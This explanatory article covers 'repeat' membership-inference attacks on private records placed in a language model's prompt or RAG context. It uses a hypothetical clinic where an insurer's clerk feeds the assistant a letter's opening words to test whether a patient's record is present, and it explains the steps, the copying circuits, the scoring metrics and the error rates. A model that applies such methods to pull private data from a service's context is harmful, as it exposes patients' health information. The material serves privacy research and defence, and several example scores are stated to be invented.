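# Repeat attacks on private text in a language model's context

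## Private text in a prompt and what an attacker already knows

A repeat attack tests whether a particular text is in a language model's hidden input. The attacker, who already has some or all of the text, sends the model the text's opening words and checks how closely the model's continuation matches the original.

A large language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, which is called the model's context. Someone using a chatbot sees only their own message and the reply, but the company or hospital running the service usually adds other text to the context, and that text can include records about real people.

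A hypothetical clinic treats only Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Family doctors send the clinic referral letters, and the clinic sets up an assistant that summarizes long letters. Insurers and care homes handle the same kind of letter, so the clinic lets them use the assistant too.

### How private text gets into the context

The clinic wants summaries in its own style. Retraining the model for that would take a lot of computing, so the staff pick four old referral letters, pair each with the summary a specialist wrote, and put the pairs in the prompt that the service sends to the model. Each pair is a demonstration, a worked example of the task. In-context learning is when a model does a task from demonstrations, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training).

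Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, write such a prompt as an optional instruction I followed by k demonstrations, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), where each x is an input and each y is its correct answer. In the clinic's prompt, k is 4, the x's are letters and the y's are summaries. Wen and colleagues put the usual maximum at eight, because further examples add little accuracy. The user's own letter comes last, in the same layout, and the model supplies its summary. The demonstrations are often fixed, which matters for privacy because the same four letters then precede every request from every user for as long as the clinic keeps the prompt. Wen and colleagues expect fixed demonstrations to become more common as people build customised assistants such as OpenAI's GPTs.

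Developers in medicine have practical reasons to include examples in a prompt. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to condense a patient's earlier notes into one line for emergency doctors. Without examples, the model kept assigning past events to the current visit, so the researchers switched to a prompt with examples.

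Four letters cannot cover every kind of case, so the clinic also connects its archive to the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents related to a query and puts them in the context before the model answers. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The system turns each document in the archive D and the user's query q into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retriever selects the k documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The system then joins those documents to the query, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Unlike fixed demonstrations, the retrieved documents change with each query. RAG is increasingly used with sensitive databases, and *SoK* (2026) systematically reviews the research and classifies the privacy risks.

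*Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* (Vithanage, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of material in one prompt. Each prompt combined hand-picked, fixed examples with retrieved text and the query. The model had to find signs of frailty, malnutrition risk and agitation in de-identified nursing notes from 40 Australian aged-care homes.

Private text can also sit among the hidden standing instructions that an operator writes to tell the model how to behave. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant in use at a university hospital in Brussels. Before every question, the software inserts the date, the hospital's location, the clinician's name and role, and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations. For each query,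 it also adds up to 20 clinical documents from the hospital's own records, with a limit of 50,000 characters, and it can draw on recent discharge letters from other institutions. In five months of hospital-wide use, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the assistant.

That system shows how much personal text a single context can hold, but it is a poor target for a repeat attack. It runs inside the hospital, and most of its users could presumably open the same records directly. The attack matters when users have no right to read what the context contains, as was the case when the Huntington's clinic opened its assistant to insurers.

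### The attacker and the letter

Suppose a clerk at a life insurer has a login for the clinic's assistant and can only send messages and read replies. Researchers call this black-box access. Wen and colleagues assume a version in which the attacker sees the generated text but not the probabilities the model assigned to each word. This restriction makes the threat realistic, since most services return only text. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that recognised demonstrations by the unusually high probability the model gave to their correct labels. An operator can block that method by withholding the probabilities.

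An operator can restrict an attacker further by capping the length of replies. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot point out in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) that services may do this to save money or for security. A repeat attack needs the model to write out a fairly long passage from a few opening words, so a tight cap would leave the attacker with little to compare.

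Unlike other users, the clerk has a paper copy of a referral letter, which a family doctor wrote years ago and which is kept in an old claim file. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the system and their knowledge of its data. In their scheme, the clerk is an "aware observer", someone who knows some or all of the underlying data but cannot see inside the model.

An attacker could also get such a letter in other ways. A former partner might find the patient's copy, or a stolen batch of practice files might be circulating online. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the letter, because the clinic's referral form always opens with the same phrases followed by a name, a date of birth and an address, which a relative or colleague could fill in. Kulkarni and colleagues consider a weaker attacker who has only a paraphrase, such as someone who read the letter once and remembers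 the gist.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used prefixes (opening words) to test what models had memorised in training. In *The Good and The Bad*, they noted that the attacker has to know the actual training text, which limits how practical the method is. This objection is fair for a corpus of billions of web pages, but it has less force for letters, because the sender and recipient usually each have a copy, and a referral letter may pass through several offices.

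What an attacker can extract depends on how much of the record they already hold. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, summarizes the research on extracting data from language models as "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) similarly found that, in models trained on patients' coded health records, a patient's age alone did not bring out sensitive attributes, but additional details about the patient could trigger a leak. Those leaks came from the models' weights rather than from a prompt, so the result applies to the clinic only by analogy.

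### Recognising a record and recovering one

If the clerk has the whole letter, they can attempt membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record is in a private set (a "member") or outside it (a "non-member"). For the clinic's fixed prompt, this means deciding whether the clerk's letter x is one of the texts x₁ to x₄ that the clinic gave the model.

Arzanipour and colleagues define the RAG version as a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the system's archive. The attacker submits a query, receives the system's answer and the full document, and has to say whether the document came from the archive. Blind guessing wins half the time. The system protects membership if no attacker can do noticeably better than that, whatever the document. Because the referee provides the document's text, an attacker who wins learns only whether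 the document is in the archive.

An attacker who knows only part of a private record, such as one page of a letter or just its first lines, aims for reconstruction, which means recovering parts of the record they did not know. NIST uses a separate term, attribute inference, for the narrower case where the attacker knows some features of a record and extracts one sensitive feature, such as a test result.

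A clerk who has the full letter can check the model's continuation against it, but an attacker who has only the first lines cannot. To that attacker, a fluent sentence about a positive genetic test might come from the letter, from a different patient's letter or from patterns the model learned from similar letters. NIST warns that when models reproduce private details from their context, they may attach them to the wrong person. The two goals are still connected in practice, as both NIST and Kulkarni and colleagues describe membership inference as a possible first step towards extracting data. An attacker who can recognise genuine records can also use that ability to separate real output from invented output.

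### What a yes reveals

Revealing that a letter is in a prompt can harm the patient even when the attacker has already read the letter. The harm depends on how the clinic chose its letters. In the clerk's copy, the family doctor describes falls, clumsiness and a change of mood, and asks for an assessment, but gives no diagnosis. Suppose the clinic took its four demonstrations from patients whose genetic tests later came back positive, and has said so in a brochure about the assistant. The insurer would then learn from a match that this person has Huntington's disease.

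Kulkarni and colleagues give a similar example, clinical notes in a question-answering tool for one disease, and NIST mentions medical studies of patients with a rare disease. In each case, an attacker who finds that someone's record is in the set learns something new because of the rule for including records. If the family doctor had already written the diagnosis in the letter, the clerk would have learned very little from the match. The clerk would also have learned less if the clinic had mixed in letters from people who turned out to be healthy.

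A "no" answer is much weaker evidence than a "yes". The clinic may have hundreds of patients, and the prompt contains letters about only four of them, so the absence of one letter hardly changes the odds that its subject is ill. Removing names does not hide the patient's identity from the clerk, who recognises the letter by its wording and already knows whom it concerns.

The same test can also help the patient. A patient who never agreed to this use of her letter could type its opening into the assistant and see what it returns. Wen and colleagues suggest this kind of audit for people who suspect their data has been used in a prompt without permission. An audit would probably need stricter proof than the clerk's snooping, because doctors use stock phrases and a partial match could be coincidence. The operator also has a commercial interest in keeping the demonstrations private, since good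 ones take effort to find and a competitor might want them.

### Text in the context and text in the weights

Most earlier research on privacy in language models dealt with training data. During training, a model adjusts its weights to predict large amounts of text, and it memorises some passages. The clinic's four letters are in the model's input, word for word, each time it answers, and were never used to train it. If the clinic deletes a letter, the model no longer has it in context for the next answer, whereas a passage memorised in the weights is much harder to remove. Wen and colleagues caution that "training data" is a misleading name for demonstrations, although they sometimes use the phrase themselves.

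The context may give a clearer signal than training data because it holds a handful of records instead of billions, and the model is using them as it responds. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that recent exposure may separate members from non-members more cleanly than in attacks on general training data, which can do little better than chance.

Duan and colleagues tested whether private examples are easier to identify when they appear in a prompt than when they are used for fine-tuning (further training). They gave GPT-2 prompts with four demonstrations each, and separately fine-tuned it on private data until it reached the same accuracy. They then used the model's probabilities to try to identify the private examples. On a dataset of news articles, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% (one non-member in a thousand wrongly flagged), the attack identified 22% of the demonstrations and 0.1% of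 the fine-tuning examples. On film-review sentences, the figures were 14% and 0.2%. Results varied widely between prompts because each contained only four demonstrations. On a set of questions sorted by type, at a false-positive rate of 10%, the fine-tuned model was slightly more exposed, at 26% against 22%. GPT-2 is also old and small, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a current system.

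In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on text from the original training, using models of up to a billion parameters. The attack requires training many additional reference models. Its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member (0.5 is guessing), stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Duan and colleagues' average on the film-review sentences was barely higher, at 0.72. The attacks differed more in effort, since Duan and colleagues trained no extra models and only queried the one under attack.

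Text in the prompt and text memorised in training also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues found that putting retrieved documents in the context made models much less likely to reproduce memorised training text. Memorised text, in turn, makes it harder to attack text in the prompt. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 2,000 encyclopedia entries, so that it had learned them well whether or not they were in the prompt. One of their membership attacks counts how often the attacker must repeat a wrong answer before the model adopts it, and its accuracy fell from 0.934 to 0.782 after the fine-tuning. A famous speech would pose the same difficulty for a repeat attack, because a model can complete it from memory. An unpublished referral letter is a good subject for the attack because it is unlikely to have been in anyone's training data.

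### Two meanings of "repeat"

Rui Wen, Zheng Li, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang named the Repeat attack in their 2024 paper, which proposed several membership attacks that need only generated text. One of them, Inquiry, asks the model whether it has seen a sentence before. The researchers worried that such a direct question might be detected, so they designed Repeat to look like an ordinary request to finish a sentence. Other researchers have since adopted the name. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) credits Wen and colleagues and uses their attack to test a defence based on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect a model's output.

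In research on RAG, "repeat" often has a different meaning. Zeng and colleagues directly asked models to repeat their context, which requires no prior knowledge of any record. They then counted "Repeat Prompts", the queries whose answers contained at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) copied from the database. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports a count under the same name. The threshold is not standard, and *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG, lists a study that sets it at 10 tokens. A low "Repeat Prompts" count therefore means that a system copied little text in answer to those direct requests. It does not measure how the system responds to the insurer's clerk, who supplies the opening of a real letter and asks only for a continuation.

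## How the attack works and why models complete text from their context

In a basic repeat attack, the attacker sends the assistant a single message and does the rest of the work on their own computer.

### The procedure

The attacker needs a target record x, a prefix length m, a text encoder E (software that turns text into an embedding), a function Φ that measures how similar two embeddings are, and a threshold τ. The steps below follow Wen and colleagues.

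1. Choose the target record x.
2. Keep its first m words as the prefix.
3. Send the prefix to the model and ask it to complete the text.
4. Collect the completion x′.
5. Compute the embeddings E(x) and E(x′).
6. Compute the similarity score s = Φ(E(x), E(x′)).
7. If s is above τ, conclude that x is in the prompt. Otherwise, conclude that it is not.

Wen and colleagues used the first three words as the prefix. Their encoder was a Sentence-Transformer, a common tool for comparing sentences. For Φ they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same embedding and lower for texts that differ more in meaning. A threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 worked well, and an attacker with a few more samples can tune it.

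The researchers plotted the scores for GPT-3.5 with one demonstration from TREC, a collection of short questions sorted by answer type. Questions in the prompt mostly scored high, while the scores of other questions varied widely. They also noticed that models sometimes reproduced text from the prompt exactly.

Kulkarni and colleagues adapted the attack to longer passages, such as news articles. They sent the first 10% of the text and compared the completion only with the remaining 90%. Leaving out the first 10% keeps words the attacker supplied from raising the score.

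### One letter, tested twice

Suppose the clerk's letter, shortened here, reads: "Retired piano tuner Ines Vale has fallen four times since March, drops cups and snaps at her husband. Please assess." The clerk sends "Retired piano tuner" and asks the assistant to finish the text. The completions and scores below are invented.

| | Letter in the prompt | Letter not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "Ines Vale has fallen four times since March, often drops cups and is short with her husband. Please assess." | "Walter Hughes has become unsteady on the stairs and forgets appointments. His sister had similar trouble. Please see him." |
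| Similarity score | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.85 | Member | Non-member |

The completion on the left changes a few words of the letter, so an exact-match test would miss it, but its embedding is still close to the letter's. The name, the number of falls and the month are the most convincing evidence of copying, since a model without the letter in its context would be very unlikely to produce all three.

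The completion on the right is also a believable referral letter. It mentions unsteadiness because the prompt still contains four letters about other patients with the same disease, and the model imitates them. This similarity between records is one reason to set the threshold high.

### Why an opening brings back the rest

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. Let C be the hidden prompt, w₁ to wₘ the prefix, and wₘ₊₁ to wₙ the rest of the letter. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance that it writes out the rest exactly is

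P(wₘ₊₁, …, wₙ | C, w₁, …, wₘ) = ∏ P(wᵢ | C, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), for i from m+1 to n.

The attack works because most of these factors are larger when C contains the letter. After "Retired piano tuner", the name "Ines" is normally one of thousands of possible continuations. If the same three words appear earlier in the context, followed by "Ines", the model gives that name a high probability. Each copied word also lengthens the matching passage, which makes the next word easier to predict.

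Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect while studying why models get stuck repeating themselves. They gave a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence twice in a row and compared each word's probability in the second copy with its probability in the first. In their example, "I love oranges. I love", the earlier sentence makes "oranges" more likely to come next. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, both in sentences from books and Wikipedia and in strings of random words. More repetitions raised the probabilities further, up to a ceiling. The copies in this experiment were next to each other, but a demonstration may be thousands of words away from the attacker's prefix.

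Models learn to copy from their context because documents often repeat the same names and terms, so reusing earlier words reduces prediction errors in training. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, a 2023 paper, analysed English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training collection occur earlier in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens.

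### The circuits that copy

Researchers have traced much of this copying to particular parts of the model. Most language models are transformers, networks that hold a list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads pass information between tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's numbers.

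Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If token A came just before token B earlier in the context, and A now appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. With the clerk's letter in the prompt, it would work like this:

1. In an earlier layer, one head adds to each token some information about the token before it. The "Ines" in the stored letter now carries the information that it follows "tuner".
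2. In a later layer, the induction head matches the "tuner" at the end of the clerk's prefix with that information. It gives "Ines" a high weight and raises its probability.
3. The model generates "Ines", and the same process then leads to "Vale".

Real tokens are often parts of words, but the steps are the same. The rule works for any A and B, so a model can use it to copy a patient's name that never appeared in the training data.

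Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same point, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Neither change happened in one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to record what came before each token. When the researchers altered the design so that a head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models improved too.

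They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all the benefit of earlier text depended on induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, for which most of their evidence was correlational.

Later experiments mostly support the basic account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of disabling every induction head in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but still beat chance, so it must have had some other way to use the context. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

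*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. The researchers removed the strongest induction head from each model and, in a separate test, the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each token's numbers individually. Removing the MLP block harmed copying at least as much as removing the head, so induction heads are only part of the copying mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but that these models still use repeated sequences to retrieve what came next.

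Models can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two kinds of induction heads. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name. When the researchers disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. It could still translate words and supply synonyms but could no longer copy nonsense. Disabling the concept induction heads harmed translation and synonyms but left word-for-word copying intact. These two routes may explain why a completion can be a close paraphrase of a record, as in the example of Ines Vale, and why comparing meanings can catch a match that comparing words would miss.

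Copying gets harder as the distance from the original text grows, at least for small models. Godey and Artzi gave 1.7-billion-parameter models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Standard models became worse at predicting the second copy as the sequences grew longer. When each copy was 1,024 tokens long, one of these models did worse than if it had assigned every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Random tokens are an unusually hard test because the model can't use meaning to predict them. Commercial models are also far larger than the ones tested.

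The same researchers built models with an extra component that points to an earlier token and copies it directly. Most of these models predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length. Godey and Artzi warn that such models may also reproduce sensitive text from their input more faithfully. If developers adopt such designs to improve accuracy, repeat attacks could become easier.

### Greater confidence in text from the prompt

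If copying works as described, a model should give higher probabilities to text in its prompt. Researchers often express this as loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text, so a lower loss means a higher probability. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 to a loss of about 4.6.

The attack by Duan and colleagues relied on this gap. On all four of their datasets, the probability that GPT-2 gave to the correct label, such as "positive" for a favourable film review, was higher overall for examples in the prompt than for others. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT2-XL, LLaMA and Vicuna, where examples in the prompt had much lower loss. They then repeatedly gave the models wrong labels. The loss on the correct label rose quickly for examples outside the prompt and more slowly for those inside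 it.

Both experiments measured confidence in the label y, but a repeat attack depends on the model's confidence in the words of the record x. The loss measurements by Kulkarni and colleagues are more relevant because they cover the record's own text, token by token. With one demonstration in the prompt, records in the private set had a lower median loss than other records. Their losses were also more spread out, and some fell in a range where no outside record appeared. An attacker could therefore be very sure that some records were in the private set, but unable to tell for others. Some of the spread may come from the test system, which chose its demonstration by similarity to the query and could have picked a different record when the prefix was short.

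A better model doesn't necessarily show a smaller gap. Duan and colleagues' attack was less successful on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 than on a 117-million-parameter version. They suggest that the larger model generalises better, so it treats new examples more like the ones in its prompt. That makes sense for labels, since a capable model can classify a film review it hasn't seen. It applies less well to a private letter, because a model can't use general skill to work out that Ines Vale fell four times. Still, Kulkarni and colleagues found the repeat attack weaker on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a smaller one from the same family, so a model that can copy text won't necessarily do so when asked.

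### Conditions the attack needs

The attacker must be able to get the model to continue a text. The clinic's assistant is supposed to summarize letters. If its software puts every message into a slot marked as a letter and then asks for a summary, the clerk who types three words may get a summary of those words instead of a continuation. Kulkarni and colleagues' version of the attack assumes that the service adds the user's text to the prompt without checking or reformatting it. They point out that a service can instead collect the parts of a request separately and assemble them itself, so that the model generates only the answer.

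The service must also return free text. Wen and colleagues describe systems that filter out all but a fixed list of replies, such as "positive" and "negative". A repeat attack is unlikely to work there because the completion never reaches the attacker. Wen and colleagues designed a different attack for these systems, the one that repeats a wrong answer until the model adopts it. The clinic can't use such a filter because its users need written summaries.

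Kulkarni and colleagues allowed 250 tokens for the repeat attack, to avoid cutting completions short, and 25 for the other attacks they tested. They also developed an attack that gets around tight limits on reply length by asking for a single token after each of many increasingly long prefixes. It takes far more messages, which makes it slower and more expensive.

Refusals are easy to misread. If the assistant replies that it can't help with medical records, its reply looks nothing like the letter, so the procedure above returns "non-member" even though the clerk has learned nothing. A careful attacker would discard such replies, along with any that say the text seems incomplete.

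Random sampling makes copying less reliable. Under greedy decoding, a model always chooses the most probable token, so it copies the whole letter as long as the correct token is the most probable at every step. Many services instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If each of 60 remaining tokens has a probability of 0.98, the chance of an exact copy is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. An early deviation can also lead the model away from the letter altogether. Kulkarni and colleagues used only greedy decoding and acknowledge that sampling could affect their results.

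An attacker can ask several times. If each attempt has a 30% chance of producing an exact copy, the chance of at least one in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that generating more completions from each prefix also tended to improve the results of an attack that uses completions to detect training data. That attack's success also shows that a matching completion can come from training rather than the context.

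The attacker also needs the record's actual wording, because token induction heads depend on matching tokens. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the repeat attack became weaker when the attacker had only a paraphrase.

Finally, the opening has to distinguish the record from others. Olsson and colleagues observed this problem in a passage from *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. Three words can be too few even for the short questions in TREC, such as "What is a biosphere?", because many questions could begin with "What is a".

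Referral letters have the same weakness, since many begin by thanking the specialist for seeing a patient. If all four letters in the clinic's prompt start that way, the model may continue with the wrong one. The clerk would then read private details about someone else and wrongly conclude from the low score that Ines Vale's letter is absent. Standard phrases can also cause the opposite error, because a model can complete them correctly even when the letter isn't in the prompt. A longer prefix that includes the patient's name would reduce both problems, but it would leave less of the letter to test.

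## How a completion is scored and judged

A completion alone is seldom conclusive. The clerk has to score it, choose a threshold, and work out how far to trust a score above that threshold.

### Four scores for one completion

Suppose the clerk sends a longer prefix, "Retired piano tuner Ines Vale", and compares the model's reply with the next six words of the letter, "has fallen four times since March". Those six words are the reference r, and the model's reply is the continuation c.

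Exact match is 1 if c and r are identical and 0 otherwise. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a looser version. It divides the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, and accepts the completion if the result is small, for example at most 10%.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared phrases. Let pₙ be the share of n-word phrases in c that also occur in r. Then

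BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N),

where B is 1 unless c is shorter than r, in which case it is exp(1 − |r|/|c|) and lowers the score. N is usually 4, so in the basic version a completion that shares no four-word phrase with the reference scores zero. For a six-word reference that is too strict, and the example below uses N = 2.

ROUGE-L recall depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

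ROUGE-L recall = |LCS(r, c)| / |r|.

*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) uses it to measure how much of a hidden prompt a model reveals. The formula divides by the length of the reference, so extra text around a copied passage doesn't lower the score. But a long, rambling reply can raise the score by matching common words by chance.

Cosine similarity compares embeddings instead of words:

cosine = E(r) · E(c) / (‖E(r)‖ × ‖E(c)‖).

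The table shows scores for two possible replies. In the first, the letter is in the prompt and the model rewords it. In the second, the letter is not in the prompt and the model guesses, helped by four other letters about patients who fall. The cosine values are invented because real values depend on the encoder.

| Score | "has had four falls since March" (letter present) | "has fallen three times since May" (letter absent) |
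|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU (N = 2) | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.84 |

BLEU scores the wrong guess higher than the genuine leak, ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish between them, and cosine similarity scores the leak modestly higher. BLEU and ROUGE-L fail here because they give "since" as much weight as "March", although only the number and the month are hard to guess.

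### Words the attacker supplied

Models often repeat the prefix before continuing it. If the clerk compares the whole reply with the whole record, the five prefix words that the clerk typed count as matches. The first reply's ROUGE-L recall rises from 4/6 (0.67) to 9/11 (0.82). For a reply that shares nothing with the rest of the record, recall rises from 0 to 5/11 (0.45).

If the prefix makes up a share f of the record and the new words score s, the whole text scores f + (1 − f)s. With a three-word prefix, f is 0.5 for a six-word question and 0.01 for a 300-word letter, so short records look more like members than long ones. If f were the same for every record, the attacker could correct for it by raising the threshold, since the order of the scores wouldn't change.

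Wen and colleagues compare the completion with the full record, so their scores can be somewhat inflated when the model repeats the opening. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the unseen text.

### Which score works best

In *Generating Is Believing*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared four scores for S²MIA, their membership attack on RAG systems. They used Natural Questions, a collection of questions with answers. The attacker sent the question from a record and compared the system's output with the record. The results below are AUCs for a version of the attack that applies simple thresholds.

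| Score | Text only | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.751 | 0.892 |
| Inner product | 0.707 | 0.829 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.704 | 0.827 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.681 | 0.858 |

The last three scores compare embeddings. Li and colleagues suggest that an embedding may lose small differences in meaning, while BLEU rewards matching phrases. When they replaced the thresholds with a trained classifier, BLEU alone still beat cosine similarity, 0.805 to 0.711. The comparison covers one dataset, made up of questions and answers rather than letters, so it doesn't establish which score suits a repeat attack. But it is a reason not to default to cosine similarity just because the original attack used it.

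Perplexity made more difference than the choice of score. It measures how uncertain the model was about the text it generated. For n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(wᵢ | all earlier text)).

The perplexity is about 1.1 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 10 if every probability was 0.1. A model that is copying from its context should assign high probabilities to the tokens it copies, so Li and colleagues flagged a record only when the similarity was high and the perplexity low. This raised the AUC by between 0.12 and 0.18, more than the 0.07 gap between the best and worst text-only scores.

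The calculation requires the probability of each token, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker can see. The clerk can't see these probabilities, so the left-hand column is the relevant one for a repeat attack on an ordinary text service.

The attacker also needs labelled examples to choose a threshold. Li and colleagues tuned theirs on 1,000 records from the database and 1,000 from outside it, although their attacker is supposed to have no records from the database. In describing their method, they also suggest taking the outside records from a different kind of data. A clerk who followed this advice and used news articles would set the threshold too low, because an unrelated referral letter resembles the target far more than a news article does.

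### From a score to an error rate

At a threshold τ, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that score above τ, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that do. Suppose three letters in the prompt (members) score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three letters outside it (non-members) score 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.85, the TPR is 2/3 and the FPR is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 raises the TPR to 1 and the FPR to 2/3.

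Wen and colleagues mainly report the advantage:

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5).

On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so the advantage equals TPR − FPR. In the example, the advantage is 0.67 at the higher threshold and 0.33 at the lower one.

The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold τ. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. In the example, the member scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89.

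Advantage and AUC are both averages, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that averages are the wrong way to judge a privacy attack. They imagine two attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

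Carlini and colleagues give a real example with an image classifier. A standard attack, which flags images with a low loss, was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members, which is rarely what an attacker wants. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, where this attack identified no members.

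The same gap appears in attacks on retrieved documents. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method called the Interrogation Attack, which asks several yes-or-no questions about a document. On a collection of scientific papers, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model, it had an AUC of 0.930. It caught 75% of the members at an FPR of 5%, but none at 1%. This is probably because five yes-or-no answers produce only a few possible scores. If more than 1% of non-members get the top score, the attack can keep the FPR below 1% only by flagging nothing. A continuous similarity score allows stricter thresholds.

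Measuring low error rates also takes many test records. Wen and colleagues repeated each experiment 500 times, each time testing one text from the prompt and one from outside it. One false alarm in 500 is an FPR of 0.2%, so a test of that size can't measure performance at an FPR of 0.1%.

### When few of the candidates are members

Most experiments use as many members as non-members. An attacker who works through a stack of letters faces different odds. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, recommend also reporting the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged records that really are members. If p is the share of members among the candidates, then

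PPV = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR), where γ = (1 − p)/p.

Suppose a thief has stolen letters about 400 of the clinic's patients, including the four whose letters are in the prompt. Then p is 1% and γ is 99. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1%, the PPV is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.99), or about 38%. On average, the thief flags 2.4 of the four members and about four of the other 396 patients, so most of the patients flagged have no letter in the prompt.

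The advantage of this attack is 0.59 for every value of p, so the advantage can't be used to detect the problem. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a case where the advantage could reach 0.98 while only about half of the flagged records were members. Reducing false positives is the most effective remedy. If the thief's FPR fell to 0.1% with the same TPR, the PPV would rise to 86%.

Balanced odds are sometimes realistic. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) defends the usual balanced test with the example of an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies but doesn't know which. The insurer's clerk could be in a similar position. If the clerk knows that Ines Vale was one of eight patients whose letters the clinic considered for its four demonstrations, the prior probability that her letter was used is one half, and a flag from the same attack is right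 98% of the time.

These figures are averages over all completions above the threshold, so a completion with many distinctive details deserves more confidence than the average, and one that barely passes deserves less.

### Similar without copying, copied without similarity

Nguyen and colleagues divide a similarity score into two parts:

similarity = evidence from the document + overlap from general knowledge of the subject.

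The second part causes false positives, because a model trained on the subject can write something similar without access to the document. The first part can cause false negatives, because it can be too small when the model uses the document but words its answer differently. An attacker sees only the total, so the equation helps explain the score but can't be used to calculate it.

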